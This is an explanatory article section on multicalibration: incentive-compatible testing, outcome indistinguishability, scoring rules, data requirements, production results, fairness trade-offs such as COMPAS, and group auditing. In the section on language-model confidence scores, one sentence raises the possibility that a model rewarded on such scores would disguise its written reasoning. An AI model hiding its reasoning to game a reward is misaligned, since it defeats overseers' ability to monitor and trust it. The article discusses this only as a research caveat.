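- Incentive compatibility means that on every process, no strategy has a lower expected error than the truth.

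The three groups, which separate forecasts well above, well below and close to the true probability, illustrate the difference. On the process designed for them, no strategy can improve on truthful forecasting by more than a constant factor. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 25% and 75% and never repeat, a truthful forecaster never uses the same number twice, so her expected error over a million rounds is about 458,000. If "close" means within 0.1 percentage points, someone who rounds every probability to the nearest 0.1 points stays in the "close" group and has an expected error of about 8,500.

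Collina and colleagues acknowledge this in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration*, explaining that reporting the true probability exactly is a poor strategy when it keeps changing, and that rounding fixes the problem. They also see a conceptual similarity between their work and truthful calibration measures, but call the settings "incomparable".

A tester who does not know the true probability could build the three groups around an estimate instead. This would be fair to a truthful forecaster, but the tester would catch only misreports they can distinguish from the truth using the estimate. For example, if half the cases have a true probability of 40%, the other half have 60%, and the tester estimates 50% for all of them, a forecaster who announces 50% every time passes.

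### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, give a precise account of what passing a multicalibration test means. They imagine a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival. The board receives a patient's file, the forecast and an outcome. The outcome is either what really happened to the patient or the result of a simulated draw, in which the patient survives with exactly the forecast probability. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no check in a chosen class can tell real outcomes from simulated ones. Formally, each check A answers 0 or 1, and

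| Pr[A = 1 on real outcomes] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated outcomes] | ≤ ε

Dwork and colleagues prove that this is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, for closely related checks and groups. If the board does not see the forecasts, it is equivalent to multiaccuracy. To see why the forecasts matter, suppose a check outputs 1 when the case is in group S, the forecast is v and the event happens. With real outcomes, the chance of a 1 is the share of cases that are in S with forecast v, times their average true probability. With simulated outcomes, it is the same share times v. The difference between these two chances is the calibration error at v in S.

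In the example with groups A and B, a board might count the cases in A where the event happened. These make up 15% of real cases, but 25% of cases when outcomes are simulated from a forecast of 50% for everyone, so the board can reject the forecasts. If A contains equal numbers of cases with a 25% chance and a 35% chance, and they all get a forecast of 30%, both figures are 15%, so this check gives the board no reason to reject the forecasts.

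Forecasts can pass the checks and still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which the event is certain for half the individuals and impossible for the other half, but no efficient method can tell the halves apart. A forecast of 50% for everyone then passes every efficient check, even though it is off by 50 percentage points for each person. A forecaster who knew which half each person belonged to could withhold this information and still pass. The board might catch her later if it obtained richer data on each person, such as the results of a new medical test, and added checks that used it.

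Dwork and colleagues also consider a stronger requirement, that the board should be unable to tell the forecasts from the true probabilities when shown either one with the real outcomes. To pass even simple checks of this kind, the forecasts must be close to the true probabilities. But nobody observes the true probabilities, so a real board could not run this comparison.

### Passing without prior knowledge

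An ignorant forecaster can also keep her multicalibration error low on every sequence by using the sequential algorithms described earlier. Passing the test therefore does not show that she knew anything when she started, so multicalibration fails by the standard of the literature on manipulable tests.

Passing the test may still show that the forecaster has learned something. To pass on groups A and B in the simple example, she has to find out that the event happens 30% of the time in A and 70% in B. With the Walsh groups, on the process Collina and colleagues constructed, her error can be low only if her forecasts are close to the true probabilities. Someone who only wants good forecasts from now on has little reason to care whether she knew the probabilities beforehand or learned them along the way.

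*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* makes this argument precise for the batch setting. Its contexts are numbered from 1 to m, and the true probability rises with the number like a staircase. The exact shape of the staircase encodes a hidden message. The proof goes as follows:

1. On a small family of groups, a low multicalibration error forces the forecasts close to the staircase. The average distance is at most a constant times log m times the multicalibration error.
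2. Any two possible staircases are at least a constant times 1/m apart on average. Forecasts that are close enough to the true staircase therefore identify it, and anyone who sees them can read the hidden message.
3. The number of possible staircases grows exponentially with m, and each outcome gives very little information about which one is right. Identifying it takes at least a constant times m³ outcomes.

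A forecaster who reliably passes must therefore have already known the whole process or seen enough outcomes to work it out. The staircase has to rise steadily for a small family of groups, such as the Walsh groups, to detect the errors. According to the paper, multicalibration in general can permit a lot of merging. In the hospital example with overlapping groups, an ignorant forecaster passes by learning a single number, 50%.

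Dwork and colleagues point out another difference from the older tests, which had to pass a true expert whatever the process was. An ignorant forecaster therefore only had to do as well as an expert does on the process where experts pass least often. Under outcome indistinguishability, she has to match the actual process on the chosen checks. Passing a multicalibration test is therefore informative, but it shows only that the forecasts have no errors that the chosen groups can reveal.

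### Paying by a proper scoring rule

A client who mainly wants truthful reports can instead pay the forecaster according to squared error, which doesn't require choosing any groups. Truthful forecasts then have the lowest expected penalty on every process, whether or not the outcomes are linked and whether or not the forecaster sees them as she goes.

Squared error also penalises merging that calibration checks on groups A and B cannot detect. Announcing 30% for the 25% and 35% cases raises the expected squared error by 0.0025 per case, or 12.5 over the 5,000 cases in A. Chance typically shifts this difference by only about 3, so the merging forecaster would almost certainly score worse. In the population with two hidden halves, a forecaster who knew the halves would have a squared error of zero if she told the truth and 0.25 per case if she announced 50%.

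Multicalibration can provide a weaker guarantee about losses, which *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) defines as "decision OI". A reader who acts on the forecasts has about the same expected loss on real outcomes as on outcomes simulated from those forecasts. The merged forecast of 30% meets this requirement for squared error, because the average loss it implies in A, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, equals the actual average. Truthful forecasts would have reduced the actual average to 0.2075.

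A forecaster's score under a scoring rule depends on both skill and how predictable the events are, so an average squared error of 0.21 could come from an expert facing unpredictable events or a poor forecaster facing easy ones. An overall score can also hide serious errors in small groups. If forecasts are 20 points too low for a community that makes up 1% of the population, the average squared error rises by only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004. A lender might accept that penalty to avoid the cost of studying the community. A multicalibration test that includes the community as a group would detect the 20-point error.

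A client can combine the two by using multicalibration as an audit and basing payment on squared error. The repair by Gokul and colleagues has this form for ordinary calibration. It ignores calibration error below a threshold and adds a small multiple of squared error. Their argument extends to yes/no groups that depend only on context. The worst group's excess over the threshold is at most the sum of all the groups' excesses, so the bound on the truthful forecaster's expected excess grows at most in proportion to the number of groups. In the earlier Laplace-kernel example, with 10,000 rounds and a threshold of 0.1, truthful forecasting was optimal up to a factor of 1.00000001. With 1,000 groups, the factor is only about 1.00001.

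## What multicalibration costs in accuracy, data and fairness

Auditing many groups takes much more data than computing a single overall score. Correcting the forecasts until they pass the audit can also make them less accurate. This cannot happen with unlimited data, because shifting a group's forecasts to its true frequency always lowers squared error, as the argument for the patching algorithm showed. In that case the only drawback is a more complex model, according to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023).

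With a finite sample, the analyst shifts the forecasts to the observed frequency, which differs from the true one by chance. Suppose the true probability among some cases is p, their forecast is off by δ, and the analyst estimates the correction from n of them. The expected squared error per new case then changes by

p(1 − p)/n − δ².

If the forecast is 25% and the true probability is 30%, the correction reduces squared error on average only if it is based on more than 84 cases. With 20 cases, it increases the average error by 0.008, and with 1,000 cases, it reduces the error by 0.0023.

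Searching for the largest gaps makes this worse, because the search tends to pick out combinations of group and forecast value where the outcomes were unusual by chance. Suppose an analyst checks 500 combinations of 100 cases each, all with a correct forecast of 30%. About 11 of them will show a gap of more than ten points by chance, and the patching algorithm will change all of those forecasts even though they were already correct.

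### Experiments on public datasets

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, mostly by attributes such as race, sex and age. They compared each model's original forecasts with its forecasts after multicalibration and after isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates all forecasts together, ignoring groups.

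The table gives some of their results on MEPS, a survey of medical expenditure. The error is a smoothed calibration error per case in the worst group.

| Model | Error as trained | Error after isotonic regression | Error after patching | Accuracy as trained | Accuracy after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 86.4% | 83.5% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 85.7% | 83.5% |
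| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 71.4% | 83.5% |

Patching helped the two badly calibrated models but only made the neural network less accurate. The patched results are the same in every row, presumably because the best setting used all the training data for patching and none for training the model.

On three of the other tabular datasets, multicalibration lowered the worst-group error of well-calibrated models by at most 0.01. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where it lowered the error by 0.03 to 0.07 but also reduced the neural network's accuracy by about two percentage points. Using 40% of the training data for multicalibration gave the lowest worst-group error, while using 10% gave the highest accuracy.

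The gains were larger for images and text. Patching reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a model that classified tissue scans, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and on a dataset of online comments its error was 0.032, against 0.043 for patching. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying the standard methods first.

### Results from production systems

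Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute part of this in *MCGrad*. MCGrad is a multicalibration method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. It fits a series of small decision trees to the errors of an existing model and gives the trees the model's forecast as an extra input, so they can correct errors that occur only at certain forecast values. It repeats this process on the corrected forecasts until the loss on held-out data starts to rise. If the first round does not help, it leaves the model unchanged.

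On 11 public datasets, MCGrad cut the multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original patching algorithm. It did not reduce accuracy on any of them. In one of the datasets, MEPS, only 17% of cases are positive. Always predicting "no" would be right 83% of the time, so the patched models in the table had learned very little.

Several differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. Tax and colleagues measured error over a very large set of automatically generated groups. Their datasets had up to 3.2 million cases, while the largest tabular dataset in the earlier study had about 200,000. They also started from logistic regression, a simple model that decision trees can often improve on even when calibration across groups is not a goal.

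That last point does not apply to their production results. In live tests on 27 models already built from decision trees, the MCGrad version beat the same model with a standard recalibration method 24 times. On another platform, MCGrad lowered ECE for 86% of 120 models. But in a second round with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as drawing the training and test data from different populations.

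### Confidence scores for language models

The choice of groups matters as much as the algorithm. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimates how likely each answer from the language model Qwen3-8B is to be correct, then multicalibrates these estimates on groups defined by the question's topic, by features of the model's written reasoning, or by both. The table gives squared errors on four question-answering benchmarks.

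| Groups | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores not calibrated | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning features | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration, but using groups reduced the error further. Grouping by topic alone left errors that cancelled out within a topic. Among computer-security questions with a score of 70–80%, the average score was 76% and the model was right 75% of the time. But it was right only 50% of the time when its reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 91% otherwise.

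Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they add information about the errors that the existing groups don't carry, and even then they may not. The analyst also needs labelled answers from the setting where people will use the scores. Nobody trained the model on these scores, so they gave it no incentive to disguise its reasoning. That could change if a developer used them as a reward.

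### How much data the groups require

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives the number of outcomes a forecaster needs to reach a multicalibration error of ε per case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, she needs 1/ε³ for the hardest families of groups. Ordinary calibration takes 1/ε², because she only has to estimate the overall frequency and announce it every time. For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 outcomes instead of 400. The guarantee for the original patching algorithm grows like 1/ε⁷, which is 1.3 billion at the same error.

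The number of groups has little effect on these figures, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of that number. Group size matters far more. This measure weights each group by its share of the population, so large errors in a small group barely raise it. An analyst who wants accurate forecasts inside such a group needs many more cases. Hansen and colleagues note that known sample-size bounds grow in proportion to 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

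For example, suppose an auditor sorts a group's forecasts into ten bins and wants to measure the frequency of events in each bin to within five percentage points. In the worst case, where the frequency is near 50%, the number of cases she needs per bin is

n = z² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 100z²

where z depends on how confident she wants to be. For 95% confidence about a single bin, z is 1.96 and n is 384. If the forecasts are spread evenly over the bins, she needs 3,840 members of the group. When the group is 1% of the population, that means a random sample of 384,000 people.

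If she wants 95% confidence that all her measurements are accurate at once, z has to be larger. The table uses a simple correction that divides the 5% risk of error equally among the bins.

| What she checks | Cases per bin | Sample if each group is 1% | Sample if each group is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bins in one group | 788 | 788,000 | 7.9 million |
| Ten bins in each of 1,000 groups | 2,084 | 2.1 million | 21 million |
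| Ten bins in each of a million groups | 3,420 | 3.4 million | 34 million |

Increasing the number of groups from a thousand to a million raises the required sample size by about two thirds, while making the groups ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. If the auditor can recruit members of one group directly, she needs only 7,880 people for the first row. But forecasts are rarely spread evenly across bins, and a bin with 2% of the group's forecasts would need a sample five times as large as the table shows.

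Hansen and colleagues used only groups that made up more than 0.5% of a dataset. In MEPS, which has about 11,000 records, a group of that size has around 55 records, or five or six per bin. Some of the worst-group error in their MEPS results may therefore be due to chance.

### Held-out data and computing time

Multicalibration usually requires holding out some of the training data, because a neural network often fits the data it trains on so closely that no group shows an error for the algorithm to correct. When Hansen and colleagues reused the training data, the results on HMDA were about as good as with held-out data for most models. But on a dataset of credit defaults, the worst-group error rose by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

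Patching also rounds the forecasts into bins at every step, and each bin needs enough cases of its own. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, analyse methods like MCGrad, which can avoid rounding until the end. They prove that the resulting forecasts are multicalibrated if the trees, or other model making the corrections, can apply a separate correction within each range of forecasts. A model flexible enough to do this needs more data to train, so the data requirement remains. Their general guarantee does not necessarily improve on the usual one for patching methods, which requires about 1/ε⁴ outcomes.

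Multicalibration can also take substantial computing time. With 100,000 cases, Hansen and colleagues needed one to two hours to try all the settings of a multicalibration algorithm on a single tabular model, and the best settings varied from one dataset and model to another. Tax and colleagues found that, with 1,000 groups, the original patching algorithm took about 5,000 microseconds to produce one forecast, while MCGrad, which does not check a list of groups, took about 20.

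### Calibration and equal error rates

The benefit of multicalibration is that it prevents a group's average from hiding a subgroup's different risk, which is what happened to the creditworthy members of the community that the lender neglected. But it does not make errors equally common in different groups. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates became prominent through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

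Both findings can be true at once. The next table shows two groups of 1,000 people, with forecasts calibrated in each group. A court treats anyone with a forecast of at least 50% as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with an 80% forecast | 500, of whom 400 reoffend | 200, of whom 160 reoffend |
| People with a 20% forecast | 500, of whom 100 reoffend | 800, of whom 160 reoffend |
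| Overall rate of reoffending | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |

A forecast means the same thing in both groups, but someone who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to be labelled high-risk in group A as in the other group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that such conflicts are almost unavoidable. They consider three conditions: forecasts are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend receive the same average forecast in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. All three can hold only if both groups reoffend at the same overall rate (the base rate) or prediction is perfect.

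The reason takes a line of algebra. Let b be a group's base rate, P the average forecast for people who reoffend, and Q the average for those who do not. Calibration makes the group's average forecast equal to b, so bP + (1 − b)Q = b, which rearranges to

Q / (1 − P) = b / (1 − b).

Two groups with the same P and Q must therefore have the same b, unless prediction is perfect, in which case P is 1 and Q is 0 and the left side is undefined. In the table, P is 68% in group A and 50% in group B. Approximate versions of the three conditions also conflict unless base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

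If forecasts take only two values, balance is the same as equal error rates, so the theorem applies exactly to the table. With more values, the error rates at one threshold can match by coincidence. For example, they would match if 39% of group B had a forecast of about 65% and the rest had a forecast of about 11%, but the average forecasts would still differ.

The theorem implies that even truthful forecasts fail at least one of the balance conditions when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A client who insists on balance in the forecasts themselves therefore gives the forecaster a reason to misreport.

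### Applying fairness constraints afterwards

The client can avoid this by asking for accurate forecasts and applying fairness constraints to the decisions. Hu and colleagues allocate limited resources by treating the forecasts as true probabilities, and they show that this method also works for many fairness constraints with a single predictor. These constraints include equal approval rates across groups, equal false negative rates, and equal rates of both false positives and false negatives.

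In the example, suppose the court must have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Using only these forecasts and group membership, it makes the fewest errors as follows:

- In group A, it labels 68% of the people with an 80% forecast as high-risk, chosen at random, and nobody else.
- In group B, it labels everyone with an 80% forecast and a random 8% of those with a 20% forecast.

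Both groups then have a false positive rate of 13.5% and a false negative rate of 46%. Wrong decisions among the 2,000 people rise from 400 to about 536, and some people with the same forecast get different decisions at random. The conflict remains, but its effect on decisions is now visible, and the forecasts stay calibrated for anyone else who uses them.

Hu and colleagues prove that the resulting decisions are nearly as good as those of the best rule in a comparison class that meets the same constraint. For common losses and the constraints listed above, the forecasts must be calibrated inside each protected group and multiaccurate there with respect to the comparison rules. For other convex losses, the forecasts must be multicalibrated inside each group. The developer must know in advance which groups the constraint will protect, but not the constraint itself. *Multicalibrated Regression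 for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives a similar method for groups that overlap.

Experiments in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) give some support to starting from calibrated forecasts. Imposing fairness after forecasting often produced fairer decisions when the original forecasts were calibrated, but not consistently.

A decision-maker can also exploit a fairness constraint. A lender that must approve equal shares of two groups could meet the constraint by lending to the members of one group who are least likely to repay. Hu and colleagues show that some natural loss functions remove this incentive, because the best decision rule under them never treats a person worse than someone in the same group with a lower forecast.

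### Who chooses the groups

These guarantees cover only the groups on the list, so a provider who writes the list can influence the result. Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly every imperfect predictor fails on some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong. Leaving groups off the list is therefore not suspicious in itself, but a provider could test hundreds of groups privately and publish only those on which its forecasts pass. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares such selective reporting to p-hacking, in which researchers run many statistical tests and report only the significant results.

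Forecasts with errors can also pass a multicalibration check if the groups are very large or very small. Checking very large groups adds little to an ordinary calibration check, and very small groups provide too little evidence to detect errors reliably. For example, suppose 50 members of a group receive a forecast of 30%, but their true probability is 40%. A standard test at the 5% level will miss this error about two times in three.

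A provider may also draw up a bad list of groups unintentionally. Tax and colleagues found that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups, which is why MCGrad requires only a list of features, such as age and country, though someone still has to choose them. Providers may also lack data on who belongs to each group. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) notes that no existing method can guarantee multicalibration without this data, and uses proxy groups instead. A provider that never records race could therefore avoid a direct check of its calibration by race.

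An auditor can counter selective reporting by choosing the groups herself after the provider has fixed its forecasts, and by testing those forecasts on data the provider has not seen. She can also search a family of groups, such as all combinations of certain attributes. Combinations matter because errors can cancel within broader groups, as in the earlier hospital example. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) studies such audits for approval rates and false positive rates.

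A wide search creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If the auditor tests 1,000 groups at the 5% level and the forecasts are correct in all of them, she will still flag about 50. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a method that limits the expected share of flags that are false. With a limit of 5%, an auditor who flags 40 groups can expect at most about two mistakes.

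Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, bound the disparities in all groups at once, even when there are infinitely many, by repeatedly resampling the data to estimate how much the measured disparities vary by chance. Their method can flag a group where performance is poor or certify one where it is adequate. An auditor who requires certification removes the advantage of listing tiny groups. In a group of 50, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so she could not certify that the forecasts are within five points of the truth, and the provider would have to supply more data.
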